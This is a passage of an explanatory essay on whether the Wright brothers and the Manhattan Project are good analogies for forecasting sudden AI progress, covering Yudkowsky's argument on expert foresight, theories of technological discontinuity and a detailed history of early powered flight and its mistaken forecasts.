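# Historical analogies for sudden technological breakthroughs, from the Wright brothers to the Manhattan Project, and their limits for AI forecasting

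## What the historical argument claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, has no precedent, so many AI forecasters reason from other technologies. They ask how far ahead experts saw powered flight coming, or how much more powerful the first atomic bomb was than earlier bombs, and apply the answer to AI. The two most common cases are the Wright brothers' airplane, which flew in December 1903, and nuclear fission, from the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942 to the bombs of August 1945. Each technology went from not working to working within a few years, after experts had called it remote or impossible.

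Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, set out the argument at length in a 2017 essay. He was responding to the view that work on making AGI safe can wait until AGI is visibly near, and he argued that no such moment would come. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky took this to suggest that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave, and less by proving that there is a fire. He argued that AGI would have no such alarm, only signs that people could keep disputing.

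History entered as his evidence that the smoke is hard to read. Key technologies, he wrote, very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, to the public, to most scientists and even to scientists in the leading group. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off. Enrico Fermi, the physicist who built the first nuclear reactor, was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. (Both are anecdotes, and how well they match the record is a separate question.)

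Yudkowsky did not think these men were careless. He argued that an expert who puts something fifty years off mostly means "I don't see how to do the thing," and that this feels the same whether the thing is fifty years away or two. He granted that people had also called flight decades away when it really was.

One reader of the essay gave an idealized example using a twenty-sided die. Someone rolling until a 1 comes up should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the successful one. If each roll stands for a year, the expected wait is always twenty years, yet the chance of success within the next five is always about 23%. A forecaster in this position can reason perfectly and still say "twenty years" just before the event. Real research differs from rolling a die because partial results accumulate, and the question is how well forecasters can use them to judge how much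 work remains.

Two further steps in the argument explain why outsiders do worse than insiders. First, the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, and nearly everyone who offers a forecast knows less. Fermi had changed his mind well before his reactor ran at the University of Chicago, but a physicist outside the project had no reason to change his. Second, tools improve. Ernest Rutherford was splitting atoms by laborious bombardment when he dismissed energy from the atom as "moonshine" in 1933. Yudkowsky suspected that experts judge the distance to a goal by how hard the work feels with the tools they have. He estimated that in machine learning, one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do about five years earlier.

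He also doubted that confident forecasts about AI rested on any model of progress. At a conference where most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panel for the least impressive feat they were sure AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He also cited a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. A randomly chosen subgroup was asked instead when all occupations would be fully automatable, and gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Part of that gap may come from the order of the questions, since the second group had first estimated when several particular jobs would be automated.

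Yudkowsky said explicitly that none of this shows AGI to be close. He concluded that confident forecasts of timing rarely hold beyond a year or two, which counts against a confident "soon" as much as against a confident "late". Readers who cite the Wrights and Fermi often have a sudden leap in AI's abilities in mind, but the historical part of the essay does not cover whether one will happen. Yudkowsky argued for that elsewhere, on other grounds.

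### Four claims in one analogy

When somebody says that AI could be like flight or the bomb, the comparison may carry any of these claims:

1. Experts failed to foresee the event.
2. Performance jumped when it came.
3. The world changed quickly afterwards.
4. A new paradigm made the difference, and more of the old approach would not have done.

A discontinuity here means a jump in a measured trend, sized by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Suppose the record for some machine stands at 100 and has been rising by 1 unit a year. If it then rises by 30 units in a single year, that is a discontinuity of about 30 years. Had the record been rising by 10 units a year, the same gain would be a discontinuity of only 3 years.

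Now suppose that the machine is useless for its job below a threshold of 120 units. The jump takes it over the threshold in one year, but steady progress would also have done so in twenty. Under steady progress, a customer who checked each year whether the machine did the job would have found that it failed for nineteen years and worked in the twentieth. So a device can become useful suddenly without any jump in performance. The prototype, the first version that works at all, is a different milestone. If this machine first ran at 1 unit, its prototype is about a century older than the first useful model.

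To estimate how likely such a jump is, a forecaster needs more than one case. Suppose she collects 200 comparable records and finds jumps of this size in 10 of them. The 200 records are her reference class, the group of past cases she treats as similar to the one she wants to forecast. The base rate, how often something happened in the reference class, is 5%. If she had collected only famous machines, she might have found a much higher rate. The research group AI Impacts has tried to make such counts for real technologies.

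Each claim needs its own evidence. Showing that experts failed to foresee something requires dated forecasts made before the event. The sample should include correct forecasts of success and sceptical forecasts about machines that never worked, as well as the embarrassing mistakes, because a single bad guess is weak evidence, as the die example shows.

Identifying a jump in performance requires a long run of earlier measurements of some quantity, and the choice of quantity can determine whether a jump appears. In *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?* (1997), the economic historian Joel Mokyr gave flying as an example of an invention that makes the impossible possible. But he also listed the first balloons among the breakthroughs of the British Industrial Revolution, and these had carried people into the air 120 years before the Wrights flew. The Wrights' 1903 flight was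 new because their machine was powered and heavier than air, so the historical trend in time aloft or distance flown depends on whether balloons are included.

The evidence for how quickly an invention changed the world is how many people bought it and how it affected output, prices or wars. Mokyr's example here is the steam engine, which took more than a century to have large effects. He dated its first appearance to 1709 and judged that its effect on the economy before 1830 was "not all that enormous", because the engine still needed refinement and good alternatives, such as water power, were available.

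The claim about paradigms is the hardest to test. Technology forecasters use "paradigm shift" to mean replacing the basic approach to a problem rather than improving it. Identifying one requires examining the device, tracing where its parts and ideas came from, and judging whether the older line of work would have led to the same result. Historians and philosophers have argued for decades about what such an examination shows.

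### Kuhn, Mokyr and Basalla

The word "paradigm" in this sense comes from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that, in his account, a paradigm gives scientists puzzles and the tools to solve them, and a crisis begins when they lose confidence that it can handle the most worrying puzzles. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) defined a revolution as a "non-cumulative" episode in which an incompatible new paradigm replaces all or part of an older one. He was writing about theories, and incompatibility has a fairly clear meaning for theories but a less obvious one for engines. Late in his career, Kuhn himself moved to an evolutionary view of science, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)*.

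Mokyr made a similar distinction for technology. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990) he separated microinventions, which come out of routine research and development, from macroinventions, which do not. The economist Deirdre McCloskey, reviewing the book in Reason's *Beyond the Margin*, gave the telephone and the light bulb as microinventions and the printing press and the gravity-driven clock as macroinventions. By this classification, a device can astonish the public, as the telephone did, and still count as a routine improvement. *The Contribution of Economic History to the Study of Innovation* (Mokyr, 2010) describes innovation through most of human history as a slow by-product of ordinary work, with an occasional flash of insight that produced something like the water mill.

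He also held that the two kinds depend on each other. Iyigun (2000), in *Technology Life-Cycles and Endogenous Growth*, quoted him on this and built the idea into a mathematical model of economic growth. In the model, an invention multiplies the underlying level of technology by a fixed factor *g*, greater than 1. Later improvements raise the quality of the machines toward the ceiling that their technology allows. Generation *x* of a machine reaches a fraction exp(−1/*x*) of that ceiling, so the first generation reaches 37%, the second 61% and the tenth about 90%.

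Suppose a new invention replaces a technology in its tenth generation. Without the model's separate gains from practice, the invention outperforms the old technology immediately only if *g* exceeds about 2.5. With a smaller *g*, it starts out worse and overtakes later. The formula is assumed rather than measured, but it shows how a new paradigm could determine long-run performance without any jump when it first appears.

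George Basalla, a historian at the University of Delaware, argued instead in *The Evolution of Technology* (1989) that every new artefact grows out of an earlier one. In the chapter *Continuity and Discontinuity*, he named the Wright brothers, Edison and Ford among the supposed lone geniuses to whom the public credits modern technology. He added that some historians reject the idea of lone geniuses but still believe in sudden breaks, drawing on theories of scientific revolution.

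Basalla gave four reasons why so many people would see breaks even if there were none, according to the reading notes in Nova (2010), *G.Basalla*. First, the ancestors of a machine get lost or hidden. The first automobiles, for example, were little more than four-wheeled bicycles. Second, nations like to have inventors as heroes. Third, patent law requires an invention to be a separate, novel thing with an owner. Fourth, people confuse technical change with social and economic change, so an "industrial revolution" seems to require revolutionary machines. The fourth reason bears directly on the AI analogy, because people who make this mistake see how much the world changed and conclude that performance must have jumped.

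Dix (2012), in *books*, pointed out that Basalla looked at components in isolation and almost entirely left out how they are combined. Dix compared his account with the work of the economist W. Brian Arthur, who held that technology advances mainly when people assemble existing components into new wholes. The objection matters when continuity is used as a reply to talk of breakthroughs, because a machine can do something no earlier machine could even if every part of it has a long history.

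Mokyr did not offer his distinction as a forecasting tool. In 1997 he told an audience of economists and bankers that historical analogies "often mislead as much as they instruct", and he thought they were most dangerous in technology, where change is unpredictable, cumulative and irreversible.

### Why flight and fission

The two favourite cases are attractive partly because of their physics. An airplane either holds itself up or does not, and a pile of uranium either sustains a chain reaction or does not, so each story has a threshold that a layman can grasp and a first success with a date. The steam engine has no comparably clear threshold or first success. Its history could start with Thomas Newcomen's pumping engine, with the barely useful devices that Denis Papin and Thomas Savery built before him, or with the steam toys of antiquity, and the choice changes the length of its development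 by many centuries.

In both cases, the man who expressed doubt went on to achieve the breakthrough himself. That makes a better story than a sceptical newspaper editor would, and a stronger argument, because if the leader of the winning team could not foresee the breakthrough, it is hard to name anyone who could. The public learned of both breakthroughs late. Yudkowsky wrote that esteemed intellectuals were still calling heavier-than-air flight impossible four years after the Wrights had flown, and most of the world first heard of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.

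Flight is cited mostly in arguments about foresight, and the first airplane carried one man a few hundred feet. Fission is cited in arguments about sudden jumps, because a kilogram of uranium releases millions of times as much energy as a kilogram of chemical explosive, and because the first fission bombs used in war destroyed cities. Fission also depended on science in a way that older inventions had not. Mokyr counted nuclear power among the technologies that nobody could have reached without first knowing the physics, whereas he thought many eighteenth-century inventions could have come much earlier or much later, depending on when the right person happened upon them.

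## The Wright brothers, 1899 to 1905

Wilbur and Orville Wright made and sold bicycles in Dayton, Ohio. They flew an experimental kite in the summer of 1899 and a powered machine in December 1903, and by October 1905 they could stay in the air for half an hour. They measured nearly everything they did and wrote much of it down, so we can tell which problem they solved in which year and how much of each solution came from other people.

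### What they inherited

The Wrights could draw on about a century of earlier work. *The Achievement of Flight*, the first chapter of a NASA history of aerodynamics, begins its main account in 1804, when the English squire Sir George Cayley launched a glider no more than a metre long. Most earlier designers had tried to copy birds' flapping wings. Cayley's glider had a fixed wing, a body and a tail, and he treated lift, propulsion and control as separate problems, each needing its own device. In 1853 one of his full-size gliders carried his coachman across a small valley.

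Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, was the first person to fly regularly. Between 1891 and 1896 he made about 2,000 glides, some longer than 1,000 feet, and he published tables of the lift that a curved wing gives at different angles to the wind. He hung beneath the wing and steered by swinging his body. In 1896 a gust pushed the nose of his glider up until the wings lost their lift, and the fall killed him.

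Octave Chanute, an American engineer known for his railways and bridges, gathered results from experimenters around the world and published them in *Progress in Flying Machines*. Chanute and his assistants tested gliders on the shore of Lake Michigan in the summer that Lilienthal died. The best was a biplane braced with struts and diagonal wires, and the Wrights' first glider had much the same structure.

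In May 1899 Wilbur asked the Smithsonian Institution what to read, and its staff sent him pamphlets and a book list. According to Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Flew*, Chanute's research had left no serious problems with structure, and engine builders, mostly German, had nearly solved the problem of power. The brothers assumed that lift was settled too, since Lilienthal had published figures for it. That mistake spoiled much of their work in 1900 and 1901, but it also let them start with control, which nobody before them had put first.

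### Balancing the machine

An aircraft can pitch (nose up or down), yaw (nose left or right) and roll (one wing up, the other down). Earlier experimenters had planned to control pitch with an elevator and yaw with a rudder. Few had thought about roll, because they expected a flying machine to stay level in a turn, as an automobile does. Invention & Technology suggests that the Wrights took roll seriously because cyclists lean into turns.

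After Lilienthal's death, most experimenters wanted a machine that would right itself. They usually set the wings in a shallow V so that a machine that tipped to one side would swing back. The Wrights rejected this method for two reasons, which they gave in *The Early History of the Airplane*, a pamphlet of their own accounts. The V kept the machine rocking, and in gusty air the forces that restored balance in a calm would upset it. They instead built a machine with no tendency to right itself and left the balancing to the pilot.

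Lilienthal's method of shifting his body weight was inadequate because a pilot's weight and reach are fixed, while the forces that upset the machine grow with the size of the wings and the strength of the wind. The brothers wanted to use the wind to correct the machine. A wing that meets the air at a steeper angle lifts more, up to a limit. If the pilot twists the wings so that the right side meets the air more steeply than the left, the right side rises and the machine rolls to the left. This correcting force grows along with the disturbing force.

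In July 1899, while twisting a cardboard box, Wilbur saw how to twist a biplane's wings without weakening the frame. The top and bottom of the box stood for the two wings. The brothers built a kite with a five-foot span and cords running to the wingtips, and found that they could roll it from the ground. They called the method wing warping. They did not know that Edson Gallaudet, a physics instructor at Yale, had already flown large kites that worked the same way.

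The brothers also thought earlier experimenters had lacked practice. Wilbur estimated that Lilienthal had flown for only about five hours in five years, a few seconds at a time. The brothers planned to fly a man-carrying glider on a rope in a steady wind so that the pilot could practise for hours. They chose Kitty Hawk, on the coast of North Carolina, for its winds.

The Wrights' 1900 glider had 165 square feet of wing and an elevator in front of the pilot. It needed a much stronger wind than they had calculated, so they flew it mostly without a pilot and got about two minutes of gliding practice instead of the hours they had expected. But the wing warping and the elevator both worked.

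### The wrong lift figures

For 1901 they nearly doubled the wing area, to 308 square feet, and deepened the curve of the wing to match Lilienthal's. Wilbur described the result to a society of engineers in Chicago that September, and his figures are complete enough to redo the sum. The standard formula was:

lift = *k* × *V*² × *S* × *c*

*V* is the wind speed in miles per hour and *S* is the wing area in square feet. The constant *k*, known as Smeaton's coefficient, is the pressure in pounds that a one-mile-per-hour wind exerts on a square foot of flat plate facing it. Engineers took it to be 0.005. The last term, *c*, is the fraction of that pressure that acts on a curved wing at a given angle. Lilienthal's table gave 0.545 for an angle of three degrees.

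In a wind of 17 miles per hour, the formula gives a lift of 0.005 × 289 × 308 × 0.545, or about 243 pounds. The glider and its pilot weighed 240 pounds, so the lift should have been just enough to carry both. But the glider would not lift even its own 100 pounds at that angle.

Wilbur thought several errors had compounded. The brothers' wind gauge read nearly 15% too high, so the true wind was about 14.8 miles per hour. Because lift depends on the square of the speed, correcting this error alone reduces the calculated lift by about a quarter. He judged Smeaton's coefficient to be at least 20% too large and Lilienthal's fraction nearly 50% too large. Together, the three corrections reduce the 243 pounds to about 102. He also suspected that placing one wing above the other reduced lift slightly further. Wilbur made these provisional estimates while the brothers were still taking measurements,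 but they account for nearly all of the shortfall.

Control had also got worse. The deeper curve made the glider lurch up and down, so the brothers had to flatten the wings in camp. Then, when Wilbur warped the wings to bank left, the glider started to the left but swung to the right. The brothers later worked out that the wing at the steeper angle has more drag as well as more lift, so it falls behind and pulls the nose toward its own side. Wilbur made his remark about fifty years when leaving Kitty Hawk that August.

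At home the brothers tested Lilienthal's figures. *Kitty Hawk in a Box* describes how they mounted a bicycle wheel horizontally on the front of a bicycle and fixed two plates to its rim. One was flat and faced the wind, and the other was a small curved wing set at the angle where, according to Lilienthal's table, the forces on the two plates should cancel. When they pedalled hard, the horizontal wheel turned, so either the table or their way of using it was wrong.

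The rig was too crude to give better figures, so they built a wind tunnel about six feet long. They tried roughly 200 small wings, then measured nearly 50 of them at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of 2½ degrees. They doubted their instrument when the pressure on a square plate seemed higher at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, which contradicted every earlier measurement.

They checked this with a weather vane made of two plates set at 80 degrees to each other. When the vane pointed straight into the wind, each plate stood at 40 degrees to the wind. As their result implied, a slight turn that put one plate at 39 degrees and the other at 41 increased the pressure on the first and pushed the vane further round, until the plates settled near 30 and 50 degrees.

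The 1902 glider's wings were twice as long in proportion to their width as those of the earlier gliders, and they produced the lift that the new tables predicted. The glider also had a fixed vertical tail, meant to stop the nose swinging the wrong way in a turn. With this tail, the glider sometimes tightened its turn into a spiral and slid into the sand, which the brothers called "well digging". In October they replaced the fixed tail with a movable rudder and linked it to the warping wires, so that it turned whenever the pilot twisted the wings. The pilot could then control pitch, roll and yaw together. The brothers made 375 flights in six days, with a longest glide of 622 feet. They patented this glider before they had an engine.

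### Adding power

Wilbur had explained in his Chicago talk why flight had taken so much longer to develop than steam travel. A boat that travels at 40 miles per hour with 1,000 horsepower still travels at 4 miles per hour with one horsepower, so shipbuilders could start with weak engines and improve them. Suppose a flying machine travels at 50 miles per hour with 1,000 horsepower. Its wings will not hold it up below about 25 miles per hour, and even that speed takes 500 horsepower, so it cannot fly with a weaker engine.

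An airplane needs a minimum amount of power to fly, and this threshold explains why powered flight looks so abrupt to outsiders. Gliding let the Wrights work on everything else without having to reach it. By the end of 1902 they had tested the wings and controls in the air, and they knew from their own tables how much power the machine would need.

The Wrights needed about eight horsepower from an engine weighing no more than 200 pounds. They found no maker with a suitable one, so they designed it themselves, and their mechanic, Charles Taylor, did the machine work. It gave 16 horsepower for a few seconds and settled at about 12. Orville wrote in *How We Made the First Flight* (1913) that an engine of that size should have given more than twice as much. The engine was still good enough because the rest of the machine was designed to fly on so little power.

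The Wrights had expected to borrow the theory of propellers from marine engineers, but the engineers had only rules of thumb. The brothers instead treated a propeller as a wing moving along a spiral path, so that they could apply their wind tunnel figures to it. They argued over the theory for months, sometimes each converting the other, so that they still disagreed. Their propellers turned 66% of the engine's 12 horsepower into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had managed.

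Cracked propeller shafts delayed the first trial until 14 December 1903. Wilbur won the coin toss to fly first and took off down a slope. He pointed the nose too high and came down after three and a half seconds, 105 feet down the slope from where the machine had left the rail. The brothers did not count this as a flight because the machine had landed lower than it started.

They tried again on 17 December from level ground, into a wind of about 27 miles per hour. Orville flew first and covered 120 feet in 12 seconds. The second flight was slightly longer, and the third lasted 15 seconds and covered a little over 200 feet. On the fourth, at noon, Wilbur stayed up for 59 seconds and covered 852 feet over the ground. Because of the headwind, the machine flew farther through the air than over the ground. Orville calculated that his 120 feet was equal to 540 feet in still air, and by the same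 reasoning Wilbur's last flight was equal to about half a mile. Shortly afterwards a gust rolled the machine over and wrecked it, and it never flew again.

### When did it work?

The 1903 machine needed the wind. In the spring of 1904 the brothers took a similar but heavier one to Huffman Prairie, a cow pasture near Dayton, and invited the newspapers. The wind that day was only three or four miles per hour and the engine ran badly, so the machine slid off the end of its rail without rising. The next day it flew 60 feet. American Heritage noted that the machine flown at Kitty Hawk in 1903 also could not yet make a turn.

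In September 1904 the brothers flew a full circle for the first time, but the machine still sometimes rolled over sideways in a turn, whatever the pilot did. On one flight in 1905 it hit a honey locust tree this way, tore off several branches and flew back to its starting point. The brothers did not fully fix the fault until the end of September 1905, and within days their flights were much longer. *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe To Fly*, published in American Heritage, calls the 1905 machine the first practical powered airplane, able to bank, circle, fly figures of eight and stay up for half an hour.

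The figures below come from the brothers' own accounts and from the two magazine histories.

| Year | Machine | Longest flight | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Kite, 5-foot span | Flown from the ground | Wing warping |
| 1900 | Glider, 17-foot span | 300 to 400 feet | Front elevator |
| 1901 | Glider, 22-foot span | About 335 feet | Larger, more curved wings |
| 1902 | Glider, 32-foot span | 622 feet | Wings from tunnel tests, movable rudder |
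| 1903 | Powered, 40-foot span | 852 feet, 59 seconds | Engine and propellers |
| 1904 | Powered | Several minutes | Full circles |
| 1905 | Powered | About half an hour | Reliable turns |

The powered flights of December 1903 stand out less in this table than their fame suggests. The longest covered 852 feet, and Lilienthal had already glided further. That autumn, the Wrights had kept their old glider in the air for more than a minute at a time, longer than any of the December flights. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian, had flown an unmanned model more than half a mile in 1896. The greatest gain in time aloft came after December 1903, when the brothers increased their longest flight thirtyfold, from 59 seconds to half an hour, in less than two years.

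Orville claimed that the Wrights' machine of December 1903 was the first to combine four things: it carried a man, raised itself by its own power, flew forward without losing speed, and landed at a point as high as its starting point. Each condition rules out some earlier attempt. Felix du Temple sent a steam-powered machine down a ramp in France in 1874, and Alexander Mozhaiski did the same in Russia in 1884. Clément Ader's steam machine rose about a foot and travelled perhaps 165 feet in 1890, but he had no means of controlling it in roll. Some writers still credit such machines with the first flight, and the Canadian museum group Ingenium titled its article on them *Sorry, but no, the Wright brothers did not really invent the airplane*. Writers disagree mostly over how much control a hop needs to count as flight.

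December 1903 is the right date for the prototype airplane. *The Achievement of Flight* endorses an analyst's description of that machine as a "proof of concept" with no other use. The first machine that could do useful work dates from October 1905, and the Wrights themselves wrote of a practical flyer only from that autumn. Anyone who regards control as the real invention could argue for October 1902 instead. The brothers therefore took between three and six years from their 1899 kite to build a working aircraft, depending on what counts as working.

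### Langley's Aerodrome

Langley had more prestige, money and engine power than the Wrights. He was one of the best-known scientists in the United States. The War Department gave him $50,000, and *The Achievement of Flight* puts the total cost of his project at $75,000, while the Wrights paid for their experiments with what they could spare for recreation. His full-size machine, the Great Aerodrome, had a 52-horsepower engine, more than four times as powerful as theirs. According to the Linda Hall Library, it weighed 750 pounds with its pilot, about the same as the Wrights' machine.

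Samuel Langley's assistant Charles Manly tried to fly Langley's Aerodrome twice from a catapult on a houseboat in the Potomac River, on 7 October and 8 December 1903. Both times it fell straight into the water. The Wrights flew nine days after the second attempt.

Langley had designed the Aerodrome by enlarging his successful models. In Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History but Didn't Have the Right Stuff*, the historian Peter Jakab says Langley had not grasped how quickly the loads grow with size. If every dimension of a machine is multiplied by four, using the same materials, its wing area grows 16 times and its weight 64 times. The bending stress where the wing joins the body rises fourfold, so a frame that was strong enough in the model may snap. The Wrights had met a version of this problem as boys, when they built larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter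 and found that the big ones would not fly.

The Aerodrome's pilot also had little control over it. Silva de Mattos (2012) points out in *Open Source Philosophy and the Dawn of Aviation* that it had no roll control and relied on wings set in a V. The tail moved only up and down, and the rudder, in the middle of the body, had little effect, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Langley had no full-size glider on which to discover these problems, because he had gone directly from models to a powered, piloted machine.

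Langley did not accept that his design was at fault. He said that the launching gear had caught the machine both times and that the machine had never had a fair chance to fly. Manly agreed and, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Flying Machines*, pointed to the damage visible in the only photograph of the December launch. But *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy* says the same photograph shows the rear wings folded up, as if their spars broke when they first took the machine's full weight. The photograph shows that the wings failed, but not whether the catapult damaged them first.

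The argument lasted for decades, partly because money was at stake. In 1914 Langley's successor at the Smithsonian, Charles Walcott, arranged to rebuild and test the machine. Showing that it would have flown would establish Langley's priority and perhaps help to break the Wrights' patent. *The Wright/Smithsonian* recounts that the institution's annual reports from 1914 to 1918 called the Aerodrome the first man-carrying powered aircraft "capable of sustained flight". In 1921 Griffith Brewer, an English friend of the Wrights, publicly listed the rebuilders' changes, and the Smithsonian withdrew its claim in 1942. A test of a modified machine is weak evidence about the original. Langley may have been right about the catapult, in which case a better launch might have given him a few seconds of straight flight. But he would still have had to solve the problem of control, on which the Wrights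 had by then spent four years.

### Break and continuity

Historians agree that the Wrights worked fast. *Invention & Technology* calls the pace of their flight research "nothing short of remarkable". *The Achievement of Flight*, which follows the work of the Wrights' biographer Tom Crouch, is just as admiring but describes the machines from the 1899 kite to the 1903 Flyer as links in an "evolutionary chain". The two descriptions are compatible because there were only five machines, each recognisably a revision of the last.

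These accounts do see a break in the brothers' approach to control. *The Achievement of Flight* says that others responded to Lilienthal's death by seeking stability, while the brothers deliberately gave it up, as a bicycle maker might. *Invention & Technology* accepts this for roll but not for pitch. It says the brothers put the elevator in front because that was safer in a stall, without understanding that it also made the machine tend to nose up or down. Aerodynamicists worked out the theory only some twenty years later. On this account, the instability in pitch was an accident, and the brothers became skilled enough to fly with it.

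Jakab emphasizes the brothers' method. In his thesis, *Wright brothers and the world's first airplane* (1989), he argued that they worked strictly as engineers, drew on their experience with bicycles, and solved mechanical problems by picturing them. Shlien's *The Wright Brothers as Design Engineers* describes the same years as a textbook design process, from reading the literature through kites, wind tunnel and gliders to the powered machine. If this is right, they progressed quickly because of the order in which they did things. A failure with a kite or a small wing in a tunnel set them back days, whereas each of Langley's failures wrecked the whole machine in front of the press.

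The economist Peter Meyer (2013) argues in *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention* that the airplane came out of decades of experiments in many countries, by people who shared what they learned in journals, clubs, letters and visits. They treated even patents as a form of publication. Few seem to have expected to make money. Orville told his biographer that if he and Wilbur had wanted profit, they would have tried something with better odds (Kelly 1943, *The Wright Brothers*).

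The Wrights' own camp provides good evidence for this. George Spratt, a young experimenter in Pennsylvania, had complained to Chanute that he was working in complete isolation. According to the Library of Congress, Chanute put him in touch with the brothers, and he joined them at Kitty Hawk in 1901. Spratt and Edward Huffaker, another of Chanute's associates, suggested that the glider was lurching that summer because the centre of lift on a deeply curved wing suddenly moves backward at small angles. The brothers flattened the wings, and the glider flew better.

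The open network gave the Wrights their starting point, but it had weakened by the time it mattered most, and they did the decisive work of 1901 to 1905 largely on their own and increasingly in private. They remembered the years from 1885 to 1900 as a burst of activity that had ended in deaths, wasted money and discouragement just as they began. They also became less open as they succeeded. When Langley heard about the 1902 glider and asked to meet them, they politely avoided him. Silva de Mattos thinks that American aviation gained nothing from Langley's excellent engine because the pioneers exchanged almost no information. Lienhard writes that Chanute, who hated secrecy, fell out with the brothers over their patents.

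Despite this long preparation, Meyer considers the airplane more than an ordinary improvement. In a later paper, *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918* (2025), he calls it a macroinvention, Mokyr's term, because it changed what people thought possible. Mokyr's distinction depended on whether an invention comes out of routine research, and by that test the airplane is a mixed case. The Wrights' measurements of nearly 50 wings at 19 angles each look much like routine research, but their decision to build an unstable machine and learn to fly it does not.

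Someone taking an outside view of aeronautics from patent counts would have found no sign of the Wrights' progress while they were making it. In Meyer's counts, aeronautical patents in the four main countries grew by 5 to 7% a year until about 1905, roughly as fast as patents in general, and most of them concerned balloons. They rose sharply only after 1906, once people had seen airplanes fly.

It is harder to say how much depended on the two brothers. Brewer, who knew them both, wrote in *Wilbur Wright* (1912) that he first credited Wilbur, then decided Wilbur could not have done it without Orville, and finally gave up trying to separate them. Wilbur thought things might have gone differently if time could be turned back, and Lienhard, drawing on an essay by Crouch, agrees.

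French work on the airplane is a rough test of how much later it would have come without the Wrights. In 1903 Chanute lectured in France on the Wrights' gliders and showed photographs, though he did not fully understand how the gliders worked. The French had talented engineers, light engines and a strong wish to catch up, but they neglected gliding and treated the airplane as a winged automobile, to be driven off the ground and steered. No European stayed in the air for a full minute until November 1907, nearly four years after Wilbur had almost done so at Kitty Hawk. The French took that long even though they knew roughly what the Wrights had done, so without the Wrights the airplane would probably have come several years later. A delay of decades is much less likely, because many people were trying and much of the machine already existed.

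## What was predicted about flight

Most of the evidence that nobody saw the airplane coming comes from three wrong forecasts. Wilbur Wright made one in August 1901, the New York Times printed another in October 1903, and the astronomer Simon Newcomb offered a supposed proof that practical flight was impossible with known materials. The forecasters put very different amounts of thought into them.

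### Fifty years or a thousand

In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that Wilbur told Orville powered flight was fifty years away. In 2025, he and Nate Soares wrote that Wilbur had expected flight to take a thousand years, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Time* magazine has also printed the thousand-year version, as a direct quotation from 1901.

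Wilbur gave the fifty-year figure in 1908, seven years after he made the prediction. He told the story as a mistake of his own and said he had avoided all predictions since. The thousand-year figure comes from Orville's later recollection of the remark. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* reports Orville's version and a third, in which Wilbur recalled predicting that men would fly some day, but not "within our lifetime". It doesn't date either recollection. Wilbur was 34 in the summer of 1901, so fifty years was roughly the rest of a normal lifetime, and his two versions support each other. Orville's figure is second-hand and probably an exaggeration.

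Wilbur also explained why he was discouraged. The 1901 glider had set a distance record of 389 feet by the brothers' own table (the often-quoted 335 feet comes from a camp diary), and Chanute assured them that nobody had done better. But the glider still had too little lift and sometimes turned the wrong way. One attempt to warp the wings ended in a dive that threw Wilbur through the elevator and split his forehead. Considering the time and money they had spent and how much work remained, he thought the experiments were a failure and doubted that he and Orville would ever resume them.

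Less than four weeks after leaving Kitty Hawk, Wilbur gave a much more hopeful assessment. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), his lecture to the Chicago engineers, he said that builders already had engines light enough for flight and that the main thing missing was a way to balance and steer. He named no date, but the lecture is better evidence of what he knew than his remark to Orville, which he made when he was discouraged and could not yet explain his measurements.

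### The New York Times editorial

Langley's Aerodrome first fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903. Two days later, the New York Times published an editorial about it, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. That same day, Orville Wright wrote in his diary that he and Wilbur had started assembling their own machine.

Much of the editorial is mockery. The writer congratulated Langley's pilot on his cork jacket, which would have kept him warm in the upper atmosphere, and described the machine going into the river with a "plunk". He then made a fairly serious engineering argument. Langley's mathematics was probably sound, he allowed, but no workshop builds a machine exactly as calculated. Most machines work despite small errors, and he thought that a flying machine probably would not. (The Wrights had an answer to this, since a pilot with good controls can correct for many such errors in the air.)

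The writer's famous estimate was that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in "from one million to ten million years". He based it on a comparison with birds, supposing that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. He multiplied both figures by a thousand because he believed that birds speed up the process by trying to fly, whereas the matter in a machine is passive. He did not explain why he chose a thousand. The mathematicians and mechanics would also have to solve the problem of the weight and strength of materials, which he listed among the "little drawbacks and embarrassments".

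In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that the newspaper "confidently asserted" that flight would take a million years. The passage, which they print in a note, reads more like a joke at Langley's expense than a forecast, but the writer was sincere in advising people to spend the effort on something more profitable. The newspaper repeated this advice in a sober tone on 10 December, after Langley's second failure and a week before the Wrights flew. Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) quotes its plea to Langley to stop wasting his time and money and endangering his reputation.

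*The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome* was more sympathetic to Langley and regretted the hostile newspaper comment more than the failure itself, on the grounds that no scientist succeeds in every experiment. The Times editorial is poor evidence about expert foresight, because its author was reacting to one public accident and did not mention that people had been flying gliders for more than a decade.

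### Newcomb's argument from weight

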